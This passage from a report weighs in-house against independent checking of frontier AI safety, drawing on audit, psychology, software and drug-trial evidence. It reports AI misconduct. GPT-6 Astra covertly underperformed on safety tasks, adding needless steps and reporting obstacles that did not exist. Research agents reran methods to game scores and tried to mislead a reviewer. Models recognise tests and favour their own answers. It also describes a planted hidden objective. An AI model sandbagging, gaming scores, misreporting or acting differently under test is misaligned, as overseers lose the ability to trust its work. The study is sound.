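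There are far too few cases here to estimate how often outsiders disagree with developers. Even if outsiders would reject half of all company verdicts, they would accept three in a row one time in eight. METR's three reviews are also not fully independent, because METR reviewed the same developer each time, and two of the reviews covered the same model and the same staff survey.

If companies could decide which reviews were published, even a large sample would be distorted. Suppose outsiders would reject 20 of every 100 verdicts, and companies blocked half of those rejections. Readers would then see 10 rejections among 90 published reviews, or 11% rather than 20%. There is no evidence that any company has blocked a review this way, but outsiders would not know if a company had silently withdrawn from METR's Frontier Risk Report.

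Developers also choose whether to take part in outside reviews. Anthropic has submitted more of its arguments to METR than any other developer in these cases, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave its frameworks the highest scores. A rate based on Anthropic's reports would probably make companies that invite less scrutiny look better than they are. xAI, whose models did badly on both cheating tests, was not among the four companies in METR's industry report.

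Critics without access can publish without a company's permission, but they can judge only what it discloses. In his assessment of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, Mowshowitz complained that the company conceded versions of his objections at several points and then left its conclusions unchanged. But he could not have discovered the missing survey answer or the training pressure on Opus 4 from what Anthropic had published. METR learned of both because it could ask Anthropic, and Anthropic answered.

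## Experiments on human checkers who depend on those they check

METR's reviews cannot show how much an evaluator's dependence on a company affects its verdict, because nobody knows what METR would have written under different terms. Experimenters can study this by changing the terms for some checkers but not others, as they have done with pollution auditors, accountants and court psychologists. They have also tested whether separate teams of programmers make different mistakes.

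### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in this trial hires and pays a private firm to audit it. The firm's staff visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant more than three years running, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates.

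Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the results.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, under new rules for two years. The others carried on as before.

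| | Usual system | Trial system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Who re-checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, on a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

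The flat fee covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit. The colleges, which did not compete for these plants' business, sent staff unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit, to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Towards the end of the second year, the staff also visited plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with a second measurement in both groups.

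Under the usual system, the auditors' reports were badly wrong. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of that limit, but the re-checkers found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the re-checkers found 59%. Some very clean plants also got readings just under the limit, probably because writing down a plausible number was cheaper than measuring. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings were false passes.

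The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5 in every 100 readings, but did not end them. For airborne particles, auditors in the trial system still reported 39% of plants as just under the limit, while the re-checkers found 14% there.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules than under the old ones. Duflo and colleagues could therefore rule out the possibility that the trial had simply attracted more honest firms.

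The plants also polluted less. When the researchers measured emissions in both groups about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could have been chance. Nearly all of the overall reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

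This pattern matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was up to 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports led plants to clean up mainly where they had reason to fear punishment. The average fall is also sensitive to a few plants with extreme readings. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, though they had reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

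Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not say how much each one contributed. They argued that the parts depended on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher pay without reporting more accurately, and re-checks alone would leave plants free to hire the most lenient auditor. There is some evidence that pay for accuracy mattered, because reported pollution jumped in the trial group at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the re-checkers might have colluded with the auditors.

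AI developers also choose their outside evaluators and sometimes pay them, so the finding that the same people report differently when hired on different terms probably applies to AI evaluators too. The 80% figure does not, because Gujarat's auditors were often inventing data for cut-rate fees. There is no sign that AI evaluators do this, so better terms would have less false reporting to correct.

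Gujarat also had advantages that AI testing mostly lacks. The state set a numerical limit, any competent laboratory could repeat the measurement, and the regulator could close a plant. A frontier developer generally writes its own threshold, and evaluators do not agree on how to measure some dangerous abilities. Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the trial's first year, and far fewer organisations can test a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments where an auditor must first learn a client's affairs, and such assignments would suit AI testing.

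Re-checking could be easier for AI models than it was for waste water in Gujarat. The water changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, and a second team can run the same test on it months later. The developer would have to supply the right copy, which did not happen when UK AISI tried to verify the final GPT-5.5 safeguards.

### Honest checkers who lean towards the client

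An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, but people who check AI systems may be sincere, so it matters whether dependence also distorts sincere judgement. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied this in three experiments.

In the first experiment, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read five short cases that were deliberately ambiguous under the accounting rules. Nine later withdrew their answers. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor.

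That is a difference of less than half a case per auditor, but the researchers had done very little to produce it. Nobody met a client, earned a fee or had to defend an opinion. The auditors were also unusually wary. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The bias shifted some verdicts, but both groups still rejected most of the accounts. The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company, but that difference could have been due to chance.

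The second experiment tested whether people could set their role aside when paid to do so. The 112 participants, who were not professionals, worked in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. All four read the same information about a fictional company. The advisers first reported to their clients, then gave an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They earned a $3 bonus if this estimate came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of eight professors.

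The advisers' private estimates still favoured their clients. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's gains and others the prospect of future business from the client. The form of pay made no significant difference to these estimates, which favoured the client even when the adviser gained nothing by it.

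The advisers knew they might be biased but underestimated how much. On average, they believed their role had moved their estimate by less than $1 million, but their estimates were roughly $3 million to $4 million away from the experts' figure.

The third experiment, with another 112 people, fixed everyone's fee and varied how well advisers knew their clients. Some never met the client, some sat beside the client and exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted first about their home towns and hobbies. The gap persisted ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and closeness made no significant difference. Advisers who never met their client seemed less biased, but with only 56 advisers in the whole experiment, the difference could easily have been due to chance. When offered a bet that their private estimate was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, 57% of the advisers took it, but only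 25% were that close.

Moore and colleagues concluded that people who have taken a side cannot just decide to be objective, and that removing the allegiance may be the only solution. The evidence for such a strong conclusion is limited. Two of the three experiments used volunteers playing roles for a few dollars, and nobody faced punishment for a false report. The advisers had also just given their clients a partisan valuation, so some may have stuck to it in private only to be consistent. The researchers replied that professionals would feel even more pressure to stay consistent with their public positions.

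An experiment in forensic psychology tested experienced professionals on a more realistic task. Experts hired by opposing sides in court often score the same offender differently, but this could be because lawyers pick experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, by Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues, ruled out this explanation. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard scales for the risk of reoffending.

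Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest gap, for one offender, was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average expert on the prosecution side would have scored that offender higher than about 80% of those on the defence side did. The scales had fixed scoring rules, but these did not prevent the bias. Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that most expert witnesses believe they do their job objectively.

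*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction": conflicts of interest compromise professionals who are often unaware of it. If this is right, a developer's assurance that its safety staff have integrity is weaker evidence than it sounds, since honest staff could still lean towards release. The risk is probably greatest for employees who help write the case for a model and then give a supposedly neutral opinion of it, because advisers in the experiments did much the same. An outside evaluator that takes no fee may also lean towards a company if it needs the company's cooperation, as METR says it does.

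These findings are consistent with the Gujarat result that incentives matter. Gujarat's auditors were reporting numbers that someone else could measure, so they could correct a false report once they had an incentive to be honest. An adviser who sincerely misjudges a company's value does not know what to correct. Re-checks and bonuses should therefore work better for AI tests with a definite score than for broad judgements, such as whether a model could "substitute" for a rare expert. For those judgements, it would probably help more to have outside reviewers form a view before they read the developer's analysis, as Barrett and colleagues advise.

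Some employees may also be biased in the opposite direction. People who join a company to work on safety may identify more with the public than with the product team. The accountants and advisers had no such allegiance, and none of these experiments tested whether it would offset an employer's influence.

### Separate teams that made the same mistakes

Independence is also supposed to ensure that a second checker catches what the first one missed. Software engineers once hoped to get this benefit from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. If the teams made different mistakes, the majority would nearly always be right. Airbus used a two-program form of the method on its A310 aircraft.

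Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They gave students at the universities of Virginia and California the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, without discussing the project, and produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 trial cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

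Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected by chance given how often each program failed on its own. On two cases, eight programs failed.

The students made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem without having copied one another. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which earlier researchers had already used and corrected. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. About half of all the faults occurred in more than one program.

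Distance and experience did little to prevent shared failures. These failures involved programs from both universities, which are about 3,000 miles apart, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

Voting still reduced failures. Knight and Leveson later reported that the average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while a vote among three programs failed on about 40. Given the programs' failure rates, the vote would have failed on about one if the errors had been independent, so someone who assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failure rate roughly fortyfold.

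The result angered supporters of the method, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students who followed no set process, that the problem was small, and that 200 test cases were too few. They also cited their own study, in which six teams each wrote a flight-control program. Among the 82 faults found before the programs were accepted, they reported only one identical pair.

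Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults and never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. But two unrelated faults can make programs fail on the same awkward input. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that their critics had used students too, and that the UCLA specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults in the original programs in more detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

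The reply quotes the critics at length, but it is still one side's account, and some of the criticism is fair. The students' programs were only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson themselves said the result might not extend to other software. The strongest evidence in their favour is a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. They report that it reached the same conclusion with 20 programs from four universities, and that one of the critics took part.

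The assumption that failures are independent matters most for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify the assumption for such software, because the failures would be too rare to observe. The same applies to rare catastrophic failures of AI systems.

The method has become relevant again. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program now that AI can write them cheaply.

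The main lesson for AI safety is that two teams can share a blind spot because the same parts of a problem are hard for everyone. An outside evaluator with a separate budget and no loyalty to the developer could still fail to draw out the same hidden ability, and a second check with the same errors adds no evidence. The comparison is indirect, since Knight and Leveson studied people writing programs, not people testing them, but their suggested remedy seems sensible for evaluators too. Hardware engineers deliberately look for failures that several components might share and change the designs to avoid them. Someone commissioning AI evaluations could similarly require the second team to use a different method.

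### Programmers who test their own code

Programmers usually test their own work first, and their tests tend to repeat the assumptions in their code. In a university course on data structures, students wrote both a program and a set of tests for it, and their grade depended partly on how much of the code their tests exercised. On average the tests exercised 95.4% of the branches, the alternative paths through a program. When researchers ran each set of tests on all 101 students' programs, a typical set exposed only 13.6% of the known faults.

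About 90% of the students' test sets were very similar. Most students had checked that the program worked in ordinary use and had not tried to break it. They had a reason to aim for a high score on the measure that earned them marks, but that score was a poor indicator of how many faults they would find. An AI developer's count of the scenarios it has tested has the same weakness.

In another classroom experiment, more relevant to self-testing, tests by students whose own programs were correct exposed 87% of the flawed programs, but tests by students whose own programs were wrong exposed only 63%. The gap may arise because weaker students write both worse programs and worse tests. But someone who misunderstands a task will also tend to write tests that accept the same mistake, and those are the cases where tests are most needed.

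These students were beginners, so the figures don't transfer to professional teams. Builders also don't always overrate their own work. Most of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were more reliable than their programmers had estimated.

In an experiment at the University of Maryland, Selby, Basili and Baker (1985), in *CLEANROOM Software Development*, had 15 teams of three write the same system, which came to between 800 and 2,300 lines. Ten teams used the "Cleanroom" method, in which they could not run their own code and had to reason carefully about whether it was correct. Someone else then tested it on cases chosen to resemble real use. The other five teams worked in a more traditional way.

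The Cleanroom teams' systems met the requirements more completely and passed a larger share of the test cases. But the experiment, like the Gujarat trial, changed several things at once. The improvement may have come from the independent testing, from the discipline of writing code without being able to run it, or from both. Most of the Cleanroom developers said they would use the method again.

An AI developer could not copy this separation completely, because its staff need to test a model during training. But it could leave the final tests to people who had not helped to train the model and had not shown the builders their test cases. The builders could not then train the model towards those tests, though testers from the same company might still share the builders' assumptions.

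### Searching a model for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers deliberately gave a model a hidden aim and asked teams of auditors to investigate the model without telling them what the aim was. The experiment measured the auditors' ability to find the problem but not their willingness to report bad news, since finding it counted as success.

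The hidden aim was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score an AI system's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on documents describing a long list of such flaws, which they had made up, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and confirmed that it also exploited others it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

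Four teams investigated. Three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three discovered the aim. Their techniques included interpretability tools, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour and analysis of the training data. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it did not discover the aim.

The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but the experiment had only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the restricted team. The teams also differed in skill. A stronger design would have assigned several teams to each level of access, or had the same team work under both.

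The training data may also have made the task easier than a real audit. It contained the documents from which the model had learned about the flaws, so a team that searched it could find an explanation of the behaviour. If a model developed an aim by accident, its training data might contain no such explanation. The teams also knew they were taking part in an auditing exercise. All of them examined the same altered model, so the exercise does not show how often they would have raised a false alarm about a normal one.

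Anthropic chose the hidden aim, trained the model, decided what each of the four teams could see and published the result. Somebody had to know the right answer to mark the teams. In a real audit nobody knows the answer, and the developer may have something to lose if the auditors find it. A regulator or an independent institute could run the same exercise by planting aims in a copy of a developer's model without telling the developer's safety staff which copy it had altered. That would test the in-house team and the outsiders on equal terms and show how much each misses.

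Like the fourth team, most outsiders who study a commercial model can only send it prompts. METR's reviewers have had more access, but only with the company's permission.

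## Experiments on AI systems that check AI systems

People did the auditing in the hidden-objective exercise, but frontier developers increasingly give such work to AI models, sometimes to the model being tested. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that staff working under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug the software that ran its evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this role to influence the tools meant to measure it. It also warned that rushed teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

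Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6. It thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent aims, and it had found no evidence of such aims in this one. That lack of evidence is partly circular as a reason if the model had helped to repair the tests for such aims. METR was also uncertain whether those tests would expose a model that hid its aims. A model with no aims of its own could still do damage by misunderstanding a test and changing it to fit that misunderstanding.

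In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who credited Anthropic for publishing this but called for independent evaluators with real authority.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes "auditor agents", AI systems that get considerable computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI plans to make this work a core source of evidence for its safety cases. Such agents can try far more situations than human testers, but this advantage shrinks if the checker has the same preferences and blind spots as the model it checks.

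### Models that favour their own answers

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. By 2023, researchers had noticed that these graders tend to favour their own output, a bias called self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises a 2024 study of models including GPT-4 and Llama 2, which found that the better a model could recognise its own text, the more it favoured that text.

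Later experiments found large differences in how models rate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other models' ratings of the same answers. On one public set of questions, the gap ranged from −38% to +90%, so some models rated their own answers lower than other models did, and some rated them higher.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a November study of answers to medical questions, addressed this by comparing how different models ranked the same answer. If a model ranks its own answer first and a panel of other models ranks it third, the two-place difference cannot come from the answer's quality. Part of it could still come from the panel, since each member may favor its own answer over the one being compared.

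Every judge in that study ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names would have done little to reduce this bias, because it was about 8% smaller when the judges could see the names. Removing the written scoring guide did not reduce it either. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount. A developer that uses last year's model to grade this year's should therefore expect a similar bias.

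These experiments measured which answer a judge preferred. They did not test whether a model is more likely to rate a dangerous answer as safe when it wrote the answer itself, which matters more for a safety verdict.

### Similar mistakes in models from different companies

A developer could avoid self-preference by using a rival's model as the grader, but this helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues proposed a measure of this overlap called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy.

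Suppose two models answer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and each gets 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4. They would choose the same wrong option on one or two of those 4, so they would agree on about 65 questions. If they actually agree on 80, that is about 15 of the 35 points between chance and perfect agreement, so their score is 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can detect shared leanings that don't show in the final answers.

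A score of 0.42 would result if the second model copied the first on 42% of questions and answered the rest independently. In the earlier example, where two safety tests each pass 60% of unsafe systems, one pass left 6.6% of systems unsafe and two independent passes left 4.2%. With this much overlap, two passes would leave 5.3%, so the second checker would provide a little over half the benefit of an independent one.

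Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Knight and Leveson similarly found that separately written programs failed together, and AI developers have even more in common because they train their models on much of the same public text.

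One of the study's judges, Google's Gemma 2, scored 38 openly available models on about 8,700 questions each, but all of those models are now far behind the frontier. Overlap on exam questions also doesn't show that two current models would overlook the same dangerous behaviour. Still, a developer that presents another company's model as an independent check should measure the overlap first, and the method is fairly simple.

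### AI researchers with a score to raise

Anthropic researchers published two experiments in August 2026 on whether AI could take over safety research itself, with very different results.

| | Reducing known failures | Judging research proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find training methods that make small models behave better | Pick the better of two safety research proposals |
| Standard of success | Benchmarks that people had chosen and checked | The preferences of experienced researchers |
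| Feedback during the work | A score after every attempt | None |
| Best AI result | Beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas | 60% agreement |
| Human comparison | 28 researchers with up to eight hours and no second attempt | An estimated 77% agreement |

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures that existing benchmarks could measure, including deception, flattery of users and weakness against jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers withheld one further benchmark that the agents could not optimise for.

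The best methods improved behaviour on the held-back benchmark for all ten failures, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat it as a direct contest. But agents cost about $4 an hour and a person costs $150, so agents need not be better than people to be useful.

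Claude models filled most of the other roles too. They reviewed the literature, approved each method before training, looked for cheating afterwards, and ran and scored a final round of simulated conversations. The search for cheating flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result.

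Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cheating, so the count would omit any kind of cheating that Opus 4.8 tends to overlook. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because this model's attempts to cheat still tend to show up in its written reasoning, but it accepts that this might not hold for future models.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This trial is closer to what a developer would want to do, and it also has one Claude model preparing another for a safety test.

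### Judging what is worth doing

The second experiment, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested whether models could tell good safety research proposals from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them. On first reading, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some had misread a proposal. Others disagreed about how well a technique would work or how to weigh a project's importance against its chance of success.

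The researchers then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, matched them 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

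Baig and colleagues identified two faults in the models' judgements. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on 18 affected pairs by 17 points.

*TASTE* measures agreement with ten people, whose preferences may be wrong. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and argued that neither they nor the models had made a considered judgement. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

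Baig and colleagues thought future models might close the gap, since Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. But Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the full test despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so strong general ability does not seem to be enough for this kind of judgement.

### Why the first result does not make up for the second

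In the experiment on ten failures, people had already done the part of the research that TASTE tests. They decided which failures mattered, picked benchmarks for each, read sample answers to check that the benchmarks worked, and chose which one to hold back. The agents then had a score to raise. A developer that cites their success as evidence that AI can do its safety research would be assuming that someone has already chosen the right benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also propose that people choose the benchmarks and refine the methods the agents find. Anthropic adds that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

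Chen and colleagues' check for side effects shows how a badly chosen number can mislead. They rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, as measured by three standard tests. The winning methods all passed, yet scores on following instructions fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. The test was too small to detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues report this openly and say that the check rules out only a collapse, but an AI agent aiming only to pass the check would have had no reason to mention it.

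*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar problems in three research runs at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. The models often raised the score in ways that missed the point of the task, and they sometimes cheated brazenly. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy code changes, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. A nominal human supervisor may therefore be a weak check on such work.

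In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automating alignment research could lead developers to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Their main concern is correlated errors, because research agents share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training methods and data, and their studies share assumptions. They point out that a safety argument can then fail even if every piece of evidence in it is correct, because its writers have misjudged how far the pieces depend on one another.

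Suppose ten studies all support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance could be one in 20. Human researchers also share biases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human safety research contains undetected errors. But a company can hire people who trained elsewhere, whereas copies of one model all have the same training.

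A model may also do safety work badly without anyone noticing. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that on safety tasks GPT-6 Astra had been adding unnecessary steps, dropping working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In a follow-up test quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on otherwise matched tasks presented as capabilities work. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment.

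An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that the model was acting strategically. He thought it more likely that the model found the tasks suspicious and avoided refusing them openly. Whatever the cause, a developer that relied on this model would have made slower progress on safety than on capabilities. OpenAI found and published the problem itself, and staff who worked with the model every day noticed it first, which is a point in favour of in-house checking.

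### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves differently under test can mislead any checker, human or AI. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the article, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

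How much it matters that a model recognises tests depends on how often it also suspects one during ordinary work. Suppose a model suspects a test in nearly every evaluation. If it also suspected one on 90% of real tasks, its suspicion would barely help it distinguish the two, and it could not reliably save its good behaviour for tests. If it suspected one on only 5% of real tasks and behaved well only when suspicious, it would pass nearly every test and could misbehave on most real tasks. A model might also recognise a test without writing that down, and a count based on its written reasoning would miss this.

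A model that recognises a test does not always look safer in it. OpenAI compared tests with real use and found that models which often reasoned about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. OpenAI suggests this is partly because of what a model believes the test is for. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results were useful for comparing models. But the absolute rates were unreliable, and safety thresholds usually depend on an absolute judgement.

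OpenAI has tried building tests from real conversations with identifying details removed. For longer tasks, though, it has to simulate the responses of the software the model uses, and inconsistencies in those simulations can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Outside evaluators face the same difficulty and have less information. OpenAI could discover that its tests were misleading because it holds records of how people use its models. An institute such as AISI could repeat the comparison with real use only if a developer shared its records.

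## Statistical comparisons from industries that run or pay for their own checks

Outside reviewers have published too few assessments of frontier AI to show how often a company's own checks mislead. Other industries have much longer records. Drug companies pay for trials of their own medicines, and borrowers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. American chemical firms have run their own code of conduct, and American food makers can declare an ingredient safe without asking the government. Researchers have compared many of these checks with checks by people who had less to gain.

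### Drug trials

The broadest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It collected 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and device makers with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reported that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Only four papers compared findings on harm, too few to show a difference either way. Cochrane had not replaced this version by August 2026.

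The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of Cochrane's standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. But their written conclusions agreed with their own results less often, so a reader who checked only the methods would have missed the bias.

Companies might get better results because they back better drugs or test them against weaker ones. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, found that makers of psychiatric drugs did both. To remove these effects, she compared trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

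Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved than when the same drug was tested against the same competitor without the maker. The gap was large for the antidepressant paroxetine. In trials that involved its maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded, against 31% on a placebo. In the other trials, 25% responded, against 23% on a placebo.

Oostrom then looked for the cause. Observable differences in dose, trial length and patients explained about 4% of the effect, though the uncertainty allowed for as much as 45%. Missing trials seemed to matter far more. Companies and universities had registered 163 antidepressant trials between 2006 and 2010 that met her criteria, but her data contained results for only 23% of them. By her rough calculation, publishing every trial would remove between about half and nine-tenths of the effect if the trials missing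 from her data resembled the unpublished ones in it. This suggests that a company could create most of the bias without falsifying anything, by leaving its disappointing trials unpublished. An AI developer could do much the same by reporting results only from the examiners that passed its model.

Drug trials also provide some evidence of a remedy. In 2005 an influential group of medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. The sponsorship effect then fell, and it was smaller among registered trials, though the evidence for the second finding was weaker. Attitudes to openness were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole drop. A 2007 federal law also required companies to report their results, but Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half complied, and no company had paid a fine. The journals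 had more leverage because drug companies use published trials to sell to doctors.

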